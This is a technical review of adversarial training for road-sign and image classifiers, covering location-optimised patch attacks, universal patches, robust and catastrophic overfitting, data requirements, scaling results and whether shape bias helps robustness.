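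Tong and colleagues concluded that robustness to one kind of covering does not carry over to others and depends on the network's design. Differences in size may be part of the reason coverings vary, since a face mask hides far more of the face than the rectangles Wu and colleagues used in training. Because the network's design also matters, DOA's results with one small sign network are a poor guide to how it would perform with another.

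*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) compared several sticker attacks on a DOA-trained road-sign classifier and found that a version with four separate patches was the most potent. This weakness is unsurprising because DOA trains on one rectangle at a time, and the obvious response would be to train on several smaller ones.

Tests of related defences give different results on how much patch training can achieve. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) used a different form of patch training on German signs, and black-box attacks that optimised the patch's position still succeeded about 80% of the time with patches covering 1% of the image. Adversarially trained detectors did much better in *REAP* (2022), a benchmark that places realistic patches on images of road signs. Even patches made for each individual sign succeeded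 only 3% to 28% of the time, depending on the detector.

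## Training against patches placed where they do most harm

DOA fixes a patch's position before optimising its pattern. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) moved the patch while optimising its pattern, and trained classifiers on the resulting patches. They also varied the length of the attack, and found that some defences that helped against short attacks gave almost no protection against long ones.

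### How the patch finds its place

The images measure 32 by 32 pixels and the patch 8 by 8, or 6.25% of the image. The attacker looks for the pattern $\delta$ and the mask $m$, which marks the patch's position, that together give the highest loss:

$$\max_{\delta,\,m}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, y\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the original image $x$ remains wherever the mask is 0 and the patch replaces it wherever the mask is 1. The attack is untargeted and computes a new patch for every image:

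1. Fill the patch with random colours and place it at random outside the central 10 by 10 pixels.
2. Take one PGD step on the colours in the patch, which may take any value a pixel can hold.
3. Try the patch two pixels further along. If the loss rises, keep the new position, unless it overlaps the centre. Otherwise leave the patch where it was.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and return the version with the highest loss.

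Rao and colleagues used two forms of step 3. The full search tries all four directions and picks the most harmful, which takes four extra forward passes each time. The faster search tries one random direction and needs only one extra pass. Both move the patch only a short distance at a time, so it can get stuck in a position that is worse for the classifier than the neighbouring ones but not the worst overall. Restarting from other random positions reduces that risk.

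Rao and colleagues banned patches from the centre of the image to keep the object recognisable. They assumed that the essential features lie there, and they found that accuracy dropped significantly without the ban because the patches hid too much. The ban rules out 289 of the 625 positions where an 8 by 8 patch fits into the image.

### Six classifiers of German signs

The group trained a 20-layer network, ResNet-20, from scratch on 35,600 GTSRB images in 43 classes and tested it on 1,273 others. They also trained the network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 of that dataset's test images. For each dataset they trained six versions, once each. One had ordinary training, and another, the random-occlusion baseline, was trained on images with randomly coloured patches in random places, which involves no attack. The other four had adversarial training with patches in a fixed position,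 in random positions, or in positions found by the one-direction or the four-direction search.

In adversarial training, half of every batch of 100 images stayed clean, and the other half received fresh patches from a 25-step attack. The network's weights $w$ then had to keep both losses low:

$$\min_{w}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{m,\delta} L(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta;\,w),\,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\,w),\,y)\big]\Big\}$$

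The tests were much harsher than the training. Each image was attacked 33 times, 30 times with 100 steps and three times with 1,000, and one successful attack counted as an error. The table gives the robust error on GTSRB, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy. The columns after the clean error show where the attacker put the patch.

| Training | No attack | Fixed position | Random position | One-direction search | Four-direction search |
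|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Random occlusion | 2.0% | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Fixed position | 2.1% | 3.0% | 85.6% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Random position | 2.1% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| One-direction search | 2.4% | 3.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Four-direction search | 2.7% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

A test with the patch in its fixed position, near the top left corner, would have been badly misleading. All four adversarially trained networks have about 3% error there, and the undefended network has only 12.5%, probably because that corner holds mostly background. When the patch can go elsewhere, the network trained on the fixed position does worse than the one trained on random colours. Rao and colleagues took this to suggest that the position of a patch on a road sign may matter more than its content.

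Most of the improvement comes from training on optimised patches in random positions, which cuts the error under the strongest attack from 98.8% to 16.4%. Searching for positions during training lowers it to about 10.5%. This further drop of six points is some 75 of the 1,273 images, too many to be explained by the choice of test images, but it could come from random variation between training runs. When the group retrained the random-position network with 50 attack steps instead of 25, its error rose to 20.0%. A stronger training attack should not raise the error, so two training runs may well differ by several points.

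The four-direction search also takes more computing time, since with 25 steps it needs 125 forward passes per attacked image, against 25 for random positions. Rao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 50 passes for each method. On GTSRB the one-direction search did best, with 10.4% error against 20.0% for random positions and 23.2% for the four-direction search, which had only ten steps. On CIFAR-10 random positions did best, with 35.7% error against 56.5% for the four-direction search and 62.8% for the one-direction search. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time therefore cannot assume that searching will work better than random placement.

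A method that needs less computation to choose the area has since worked well for detectors. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cut each training patch into small squares and kept the half with the largest gradients. Choosing the squares this way takes one forward and one backward pass. Against a patch that hides people from the detector, average precision was 77.6 with this method and 59.0 when they kept a random half.

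### Why clean accuracy held up

Adversarial training with pixel noise usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did for Mądry and colleagues. Patch training did not measurably lower it for Rao and colleagues. On GTSRB, the clean error was 2.7% after ordinary training, and 2.4% and 2.7% after patch training with the two searches. The lower figures in the table don't show an improvement either, since 2.7% of 1,273 images is about 34 errors and 2.0% is about 25. On CIFAR-10, the clean error was 8.7% and 8.8% with the two searches, and 9.7% after ordinary training.

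They suggest, but did not test, that this is because patched images lie far from clean ones. An image with faint noise is almost identical to the original, so training on it forces the network to ignore faint details, including some that help it classify clean images. A patched image looks unlike any clean image, and about 94% of its pixels are unchanged, so the network can still use fine detail in the rest of the picture.

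The clean half of each batch is probably not the main reason, because Rao and colleagues point out that the same mixture still lowers accuracy when the attack is noise. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) provide better evidence in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*. They trained the same kind of network by the same method against both threats, using Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy was 55% after ordinary training, 59% after training against patches and 48% after training against noise with a limit of 20.

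The protected centre may have helped too. DOA let its rectangles land anywhere, and it lowered clean accuracy. This comparison is only a hint, because the data and the network were different, but it fits with the drop in accuracy that Rao and colleagues saw when they let patches cover the middle.

### How attack effort changes the result

Rao and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks with weaker and stronger versions of an attack that puts the patch in a random position and leaves it there. The table shows the robust error, with three restarts per image in the first three columns of results and 30 in the last.

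| Training | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Random occlusion | 54.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Fixed position | 31.2% | 43.3% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| Random position | 16.4% | 18.1% | 57.2% | 33.0% |

Random occlusion looks like a real defence against a ten-step attack, where it does 42 points better than ordinary training, but the advantage shrinks to 2.5 points when the attack runs for 1,000 steps. It isn't adversarial training, whatever the training images look like. Covering random parts of images teaches a network to cope with missing information, but an adversarial patch also adds misleading information, which random colours rarely do.

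The random-position network does have some real resistance, but a weak attack overstates it here too. The network's error rises only from 16.4% to 18.1% between 10 and 100 steps, then more than triples by 1,000 steps. A tester who stopped at 100 steps could reasonably have concluded that the attack had converged, so a flat stretch in the results is poor evidence of convergence.

Adding steps to an attack has a different effect from adding restarts. The attacks in the last two columns both use 3,000 steps per image in total, but long attacks do far more damage to the random-position network, while many short ones do slightly more to the random-occlusion network. The group therefore combined long attacks with restarts in its main tests. This raised the random-position network's error on CIFAR-10 to 60.9%, and to 63.3% with the four-direction search. The best CIFAR-10 network from the original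 six, trained with that search, still had 45.1% error.

The figures of about 10% on GTSRB come from the combined test, so they are much more reliable than a ten-step result would be. But the tests with increasing attack effort cover only CIFAR-10, so a longer attack could still raise the figures on road signs.

### One patch for every image

An attacker on a street cannot compute a new patch for each camera frame, so a universal patch, a single pattern optimised over many images, is a more realistic attack. Rao and colleagues expected their training to protect against such patches. On CIFAR-10, a universal patch aimed at one label caused 74.8% error in the ordinary network and 9.1% in the network trained with the four-direction search.

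Metzen and colleagues at Bosch got a much worse result for training on image-specific patches. On Tiny ImageNet, with patches covering 14% of the image, accuracy under the strongest universal patch was 6%, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Their defence was weaker because it used five attack steps per image and no position search, and their test was harder because the patches were more than twice as large relative to the image. They also tried many attack settings and kept the most damaging. Only a few settings broke these networks, so a single universal attack, such as the one on CIFAR-10, can easily miss the weakness.

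Training directly on universal patches takes a lot of computation, because the best patch changes whenever the network's weights do, and finding it again takes thousands of steps. Metzen and colleagues instead kept a stock of patches and improved them alongside the network. For each training image, their method takes a patch from the stock, strengthens it with a few attack steps and trains the network on the result. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the strengthened one. Each patch has its own wrong label as a target, so that the patches do not all exploit the same weakness. With 1,000 stored patches, worst-case accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 53%.

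They also applied the method to a YOLOv3 detector of traffic lights, with ten stored patches that covered 0.45% of the image. Without an attack, every version had an average precision of 0.41 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The worst patch reduced this to 0.09 after ordinary training and to 0.38 after the best version of their training, which started its stored patches from pieces of real photographs. The undefended detector lost precision mostly because it reported false lights on or near the patch, though it still found most of the real lights it had found before.

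The measured robustness of an older method, which trains against a single evolving patch, also depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Against patches that started from random colours, its average precision was 0.40, so the attack appeared to have no effect. When the attacker allowed only smooth patterns, average precision fell to 0.26.

These experiments were all digital, and the patches never overlapped a light. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) later put printed patches beneath real traffic lights and sometimes made a research vehicle treat red as green, but they attacked detectors that had not been trained against patches. It is still unknown how well Metzen and colleagues' defence would work against printed patches.

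Updating the patches during training seems to be essential. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, trained a YOLOv10 person detector on finished patches, optimised new ones against the hardened detector, and repeated the cycle up to five times. New patches kept working, and the group concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough. However, their detectors trained on only one to three new patches per round, with or without the patches from earlier rounds. Because no patch changed while the detector was learning, the result is stronger evidence against training on a fixed collection than against the methods of Rao or Metzen and their colleagues.

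### The centre of the sign

Keeping patches off the centre is defensible, because a patch that hides the digits of a speed limit also stops a person from reading the sign, and the image is then no longer an adversarial example. But many stickers cover part of a symbol and leave it readable, and a fixed square of 10 by 10 pixels cannot separate these cases. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception* that effective attacks on signs typically cover the numbers, text or pictogram. The robust errors of about 10% do not measure robustness to such attacks.

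Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured how much the centre of the image matters on GTSRB. They covered part of each image with a blank mask of 9 by 9 pixels, only slightly larger than Rao and colleagues' patch. An ordinary network had an error rate of about 3% with the mask at the border, and 50% to 59% with it at one of the four most central positions. The central masks caused these errors without any misleading pattern, because signs for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. Rao and colleagues tested the positions where a patch hides the least of what a classifier needs to recognise a sign.

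Training can remove part of this weakness. Saxena and colleagues trained networks on images with two blank masks each, with extra weight on the central area. This largely eliminated the errors from central masks. Against optimised patches, masking alone gave mixed results, much like random occlusion. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.0% in a small network and rose from 76.6% to 80.7% in a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet.

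The masks were more useful inside PatchCleanser, a defence that classifies an image repeatedly with different parts covered. If the label is correct under every pair of its 36 masks, no single patch anywhere in the image can change the answer, up to a stated size, here 2.4% of the image. The share of test signs with this guarantee rose from 4.8% to 60.0% for the ResNet-50. Unlike a robust error, that figure does not depend on how long an attacker tries, and it covers patches over the centre. PatchCleanser needs up to 666 classifications per sign, and the other 40% of signs have no guarantee.

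Neither study shows how well position-optimised training would protect against stickers on the face of a sign, nor does a recent comparison. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested ten defences on GTSRB and LISA against shadows, light and printable patches, but left out adversarial training because they allowed only clean training images.

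## Training longer on attacked images: overfitting and underfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that training for too long on attacked images makes a network much less robust. In ordinary training, by contrast, extra passes through the data rarely make a large network worse on new images, so developers often train for as long as they can.

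### Robust accuracy peaks early

Rice and colleagues ran PGD training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The robust error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust error on training images kept falling.

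| Images | Noise limit | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, end | Clean error, best epoch | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The rise on CIFAR-10 amounts to about 820 of the 10,000 test images, far too many to be due to chance. The ImageNet figures are less certain. The group continued training a published network, and the network's robust error still varied by about nine points over the last five epochs.

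Clean error is a poor indicator of robust overfitting. It fell slightly on three of the four datasets while robust error rose, so a developer who saves the version with the best clean accuracy may well choose a less robust one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best epoch but not at its last. The final network still classified the unaltered images correctly, but it had memorised chance details of its training images, which made it more sensitive to small changes in new ones.

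### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. Choosing the best epoch by its test error would be a form of cheating, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust error on those, and kept the version that did best. Its robust error on the test images was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best version overall. (These figures are for a smaller network than the one in the table above.)

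They compared this with common remedies for ordinary overfitting, each at its best setting:

| Remedy | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the sum of weight sizes | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the sum of squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanking a random square) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
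| 500,000 extra images labelled by another network | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Using the extra images was the only method that clearly outperformed early stopping alone, and it did so only when combined with early stopping, because robust error varied widely between epochs late in training. Larger networks did better at both their best and last epochs, but the gap between those epochs remained.

TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust loss, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 42.3% using the same network design and number of attack steps. Much of the apparent advance had come from comparing a TRADES network near its best performance with a PGD network trained well past its own.

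Robust accuracy can still decline late in training with newer methods. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that Muon, a recent way of computing weight updates, improves the early and middle stages of training but does not prevent this decline, and recommended early stopping based on robust validation accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that avoids the decline by using training attacks aimed more directly at causing wrong labels. The model at the end of training performs about as well as the best one from the same run, but with early stopping the method only matches older ones.

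### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already found a large gap between training and test accuracy on attacked images. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean ones. They suspected that the dataset was too small, and proved for a simplified problem that robust learning needs more examples.

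In this problem, an image is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The average image is $\theta$ for one class and $-\theta$ for the other, and the entries of $\theta$ have typical size 1. Each example is its class average plus random noise of size $\sigma$, which may grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. A simple learner estimates $\theta$ by averaging $n$ examples, after flipping the sign of those from the second class. To classify a new image, it multiplies each number in the image by the matching entry of the estimate and adds the results.

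A single example is enough for 1% error on clean images. The estimate is then mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels in the sum, while the contributions from $\theta$ add up to about $d$. An attacker can prevent the cancelling. As in the FGSM calculation, changing every value by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the weights, and here those weights include the noise. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out constants, the classification survives if

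$$\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

For a fixed noise limit $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. For colour images, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 at 32 by 32 pixels and 111 at 64 by 64. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning method has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than guessing.

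The result depends on the kind of data, and real photographs are not averages plus noise. In a second model, where every value is either black or white, rounding each value removes the attacker's noise, and robust learning needs no extra examples. Adding a similar step helped on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but not on CIFAR-10. Rounding would probably not help much with photographs of road signs, which contain many intermediate shades. In the experiments on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did, which supports the main argument.

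The extra examples do not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that in the same two-class problem, one labelled example is sufficient given enough unlabelled ones. This would suit vehicle developers, who can record video much faster than people can label it. Another source of data is a large general collection, used for adversarial pre-training.

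### Sudden failure in one-step training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a network trained with FGSM can suddenly lose its resistance to PGD during training, and called this catastrophic overfitting. They also found that starting the single step from a random point within the noise limit can prevent it. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

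| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
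| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

With both attacks that led to 0%, the network trains almost entirely on changes of the maximum size. A step of 8 from the original image moves almost every value by exactly 8, and a step of 16 from anywhere within the limit always ends at the limit. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the network then learns to make its gradient misleading, so a single step no longer finds a harmful change even though many exist.

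Someone who monitors only accuracy under the training attack would mistake catastrophic overfitting for success. In a CIFAR-10 run in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD collapsed around epoch 13, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped on both training and test images. Running PGD on a small batch of training images is enough to reveal this problem, but not robust overfitting, which does not show on training images.

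A random start does not always prevent the collapse. The step of 10 that worked in Wong and colleagues' short runs failed when Rice and colleagues trained for longer. A step of 7 avoided the collapse, but robust overfitting still raised the error from 53.7% to 59.8%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that half the CIFAR-10 runs of a strong one-step method collapsed. It prevented the collapse by keeping a running average of the weights and returning to it whenever robustness on validation images dropped too far.

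This failure also limits what we can conclude from early results on road signs. Aung and colleagues made their attacked GTSRB images with FGSM and a method that changes the most influential pixels, so the 91.5% accuracy of their defended classifier does not show whether it would have withstood PGD.

### Too small a network or too strong an attack

If the network is too small or the attacker is allowed to change the images too much, robust loss stays high even on the training images. Early stopping cannot help in this case, because no earlier checkpoint has better robust accuracy.

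Wu and colleagues reached this point on LISA signs with a noise limit of 32. According to their main text, clean error was above 90% with both plain PGD training and the curriculum, while random guessing among 16 sign types would give about 94% error. An appendix table gives the curriculum network 65.6% clean accuracy, which conflicts with the main text unless the main text refers only to the 40 stop signs. By either figure the network had become useless for driving, and Wu and colleagues left it out of their plots.

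A limit of 32 lets each pixel value move by an eighth of the brightness range in either direction. If images of two different signs differ by no more than 64 at any pixel value, the attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between them, and no classifier can then label both correctly. Two dim, low-contrast crops could be that similar.

Plain training at a limit of 16 failed for a different reason. The network learned with the curriculum, so it was large enough for the task and had only failed to start learning under plain training.

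Changing the signs could make the classifier's task easier. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* optimised sign designs so that classifiers could tell the signs apart more reliably under attack. In one test on synthetic images, this increased the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier by 16.59%. Replacing the signs on real roads would take far longer than retraining a network.

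### The cost in clean accuracy

Noise training lowers clean accuracy because the network also learns to ignore some faint but useful details. Clean accuracy falls further as the noise limit rises. When Wong and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers with the one-step method, clean accuracy was 60.9% at a limit of 2 and 55.5% at a limit of 4.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) estimated this loss of accuracy on clean images for 186 published robust networks. Where figures existed for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The noise limit was 8 for both CIFAR datasets and 4 for ImageNet. The figures for ordinary networks came from other people's training runs, so these gaps are approximate.

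Even a small drop in accuracy can matter for road signs. The accuracy of Wu and colleagues' best noise-trained network was less than two percentage points below that of the ordinary network, but it made 34 errors on the clean validation images instead of 15.

Some theorists have argued that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, still describe it as a major limitation of adversarial training. They train one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked ones, blend the weights of the two, and periodically restart both copies from the blend. They report a better balance than earlier methods. But the best CIFAR-10 networks have improved on both measures since 2017, so the trade-off is not fixed, and part of the early loss of accuracy must have come from too little data, small networks or poor training.

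### Generated images, larger networks and the current best

Much of this improvement came from scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on hundreds of millions of images from generative models, mixing in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. They also used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it for the finished network. Their largest network had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at a limit of 8, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the large network of Mądry and colleagues in 2017. The newer network was also tested on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is a harder test than the one used in 2017.

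Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fit suggests that networks and data should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous best network was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights beat that one, which had 267 million, by about a point for the same amount of training computation.

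The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. They combined their answers with GPT-4's and judged that 727 of the images no longer showed a recognisable object of the original class. People get these images wrong too, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. If people recognised all the images that the network had classified correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. That estimate rests on only three people, all involved in the research. The team estimates that reaching about 90% by scale alone would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors.

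The highest robust accuracies in July 2026 on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, were as follows, according to Bunzel:

| Images | Noise limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All three results come from MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that adjusts a network's features after training. The newest network on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so better results from 2025 or 2026 may exist elsewhere. The table covers only pixel noise, and even there the best CIFAR-10 network fails on about a quarter of the images.

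### Evidence from road signs

The measurements of robust overfitting above come from general photographs and house numbers. No published study seems to have measured it on the road-sign datasets GTSRB or LISA. Some researchers have used PGD training on GTSRB for other purposes. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which concerns the stability of explanations for a network's decisions, enlarged the 34,799 training images to 430,000 with rotated, shifted and tilted copies. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) used a similarly enlarged set for seven-step PGD training at a limit of 8.

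There are two reasons to expect sign classifiers to overfit. With 30 images of each physical sign, 34,799 images show only about 1,160 signs, or 27 per class, and altered copies add no new signs. House numbers are perhaps the closest match to signs among Rice and colleagues' collections, and robust error on them rose by 6.6 points. But all signs of one type share a printed design, so they vary less than photographs of dogs do. Long training also does not always ruin a sign classifier, since Li and Ji's stayed robust to stickers after 5,000 passes through the LISA data.

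A developer who uses early stopping on GTSRB should validate on physical signs that don't appear in the training images, as the benchmark's makers did for its test set, because a validation set of randomly chosen images could hide the rise in robust error.

### Reading the four loss curves

Plotting clean and robust loss on both training and test images helps to distinguish overfitting from underfitting. Robust loss should be measured with a multi-step attack, even if training uses a single-step one.

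| Problem | Clean loss, training | Clean loss, test | Robust loss, training | Robust loss, test | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust overfitting | Falls | Roughly level | Keeps falling | Falls, then rises | Early stopping, more data |
| Sudden one-step failure | Low | Low | Jumps up | Jumps up | Random start, more attack steps |
| Underfitting, all images | High | High | High | High | Larger network, curriculum, lower noise limit |
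| Underfitting, attacked images only | Low | Low | High | High | Larger network, curriculum, lower noise limit |
| Distribution shift in the photographs | Low | High | Low | High | Training images from the new conditions |

Distribution shift and overfitting can look alike at the end of training, since both leave a wide gap between training and test performance. Measuring the loss on held-out images from the training collection can distinguish them, because only overfitting raises that loss.

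A model's weakness to a new kind of attack, such as stickers instead of noise, may not show in any of the four curves. Finding it requires another robust curve, computed with stickers.

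## Learning shapes first and road signs second

Photographs of attacked road signs are scarce, but a computer can draw any number of octagons and circles. In *Adversary ML Resilience in Autonomous Driving Through Human Centered Perception Mechanisms*, Shah (2023) trained a small network on geometric shapes and tested it on road signs. Shah hoped the network would recognise signs by their shape, as people often do, making it harder to mislead with tape or graffiti. Shah did the work in a ten-week undergraduate research programme and warned against applying the results to life-or-death situations.

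### The case for shapes

A stop sign is usually the only sign on the road with eight sides, so drivers can recognise it even when snow covers the word. Stickers on the face of the sign leave this outline intact. A network that relied on the outline would still have good evidence for the right label, even if the pattern inside were misleading. Shape images are also easy to produce, because a program that draws an octagon can label it automatically.

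Outlines alone cannot identify every sign, though. *CARE* (2022) describes a recogniser for 12 types of German sign, eight of which are round: speed limits of 20, 50 and 120, the end of a limit, "do not enter", "no vehicles", "keep right" and "turn left". To tell these apart, a network has to use the inside of the sign, which is where an attacker puts the stickers.

Even an octagon and a circle are hard to tell apart from a distance. If the corners of an octagon touch a circle of radius $R$, the gap between the two outlines is widest at the middle of each side, where it measures

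$$R\,(1-\cos 22.5^\circ) \approx 0.076\,R$$

Speed-limit signs are round in Germany and in Russia, where Shah's sign photographs come from. At a width of 32 pixels, the outline of a stop sign therefore differs from that of a speed-limit sign by only about 1.2 pixels.

Shape can also be used to check an ordinary classifier. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* adds a separate model that uses only the border pixels to predict whether the sign is an octagon. The two models are linked by a rule that a stop sign must be an octagon. If the main classifier outputs "stop" for a round sign, the system has reason to doubt the label. *CARE* similarly combines its main classifier with 20 smaller models that detect borders and contents.

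### Shape bias and resistance to attack

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) popularised the idea that networks neglect shape. They made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet photographs, the figure was 22%.

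The group then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images chose the shape 81% of the time. It also handled noise, changes in contrast and most other distortions better, although blur reduced its accuracy more. However, nobody had optimised these distortions to fool the network, so the result doesn't show that using shape protects against an attacker.

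Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, ran a PGD attack on networks trained with and without stylised images. At the smaller of two attack limits, accuracy was 52.1% after training on ordinary images, 39.6% after training on stylised images alone and 53.9% after training on both. Part of the drop with stylised images alone probably reflects lower clean accuracy, since Geirhos and colleagues' network trained only on stylised images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, against 76.1% for the standard network. Still, favouring shape gave at best a small gain, and the attack had only three steps.

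*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) also found no general benefit from a preference for shape, in a broader comparison of 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. The networks with the highest accuracy under PGD were all adversarially trained, and the best of them relied on shape and texture about equally. Among the other networks, those with a stronger preference for shape were not more accurate under attack.

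Adversarial training may make a network rely more on shape, which would explain why the two seemed linked. Utrera and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network classified 20.1% of stylised images correctly, compared with 11.4% for an ordinary one. But *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that individual units in such networks mostly detect simple features useful for both shape and texture.

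In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question how researchers measure these preferences, because the usual score is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%, and a network's score can rise simply because it has become worse at recognising textures. On the older test, adversarial training seemed to increase the preference for shape more than methods designed for that purpose did. On the group's new test, which uses clearer images, it had no significant effect.

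In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information from images at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The network relied mainly on local shapes, such as edges and small parts. Stickers add false edges and parts, so they could mislead such a network even when the sign's outline is intact.

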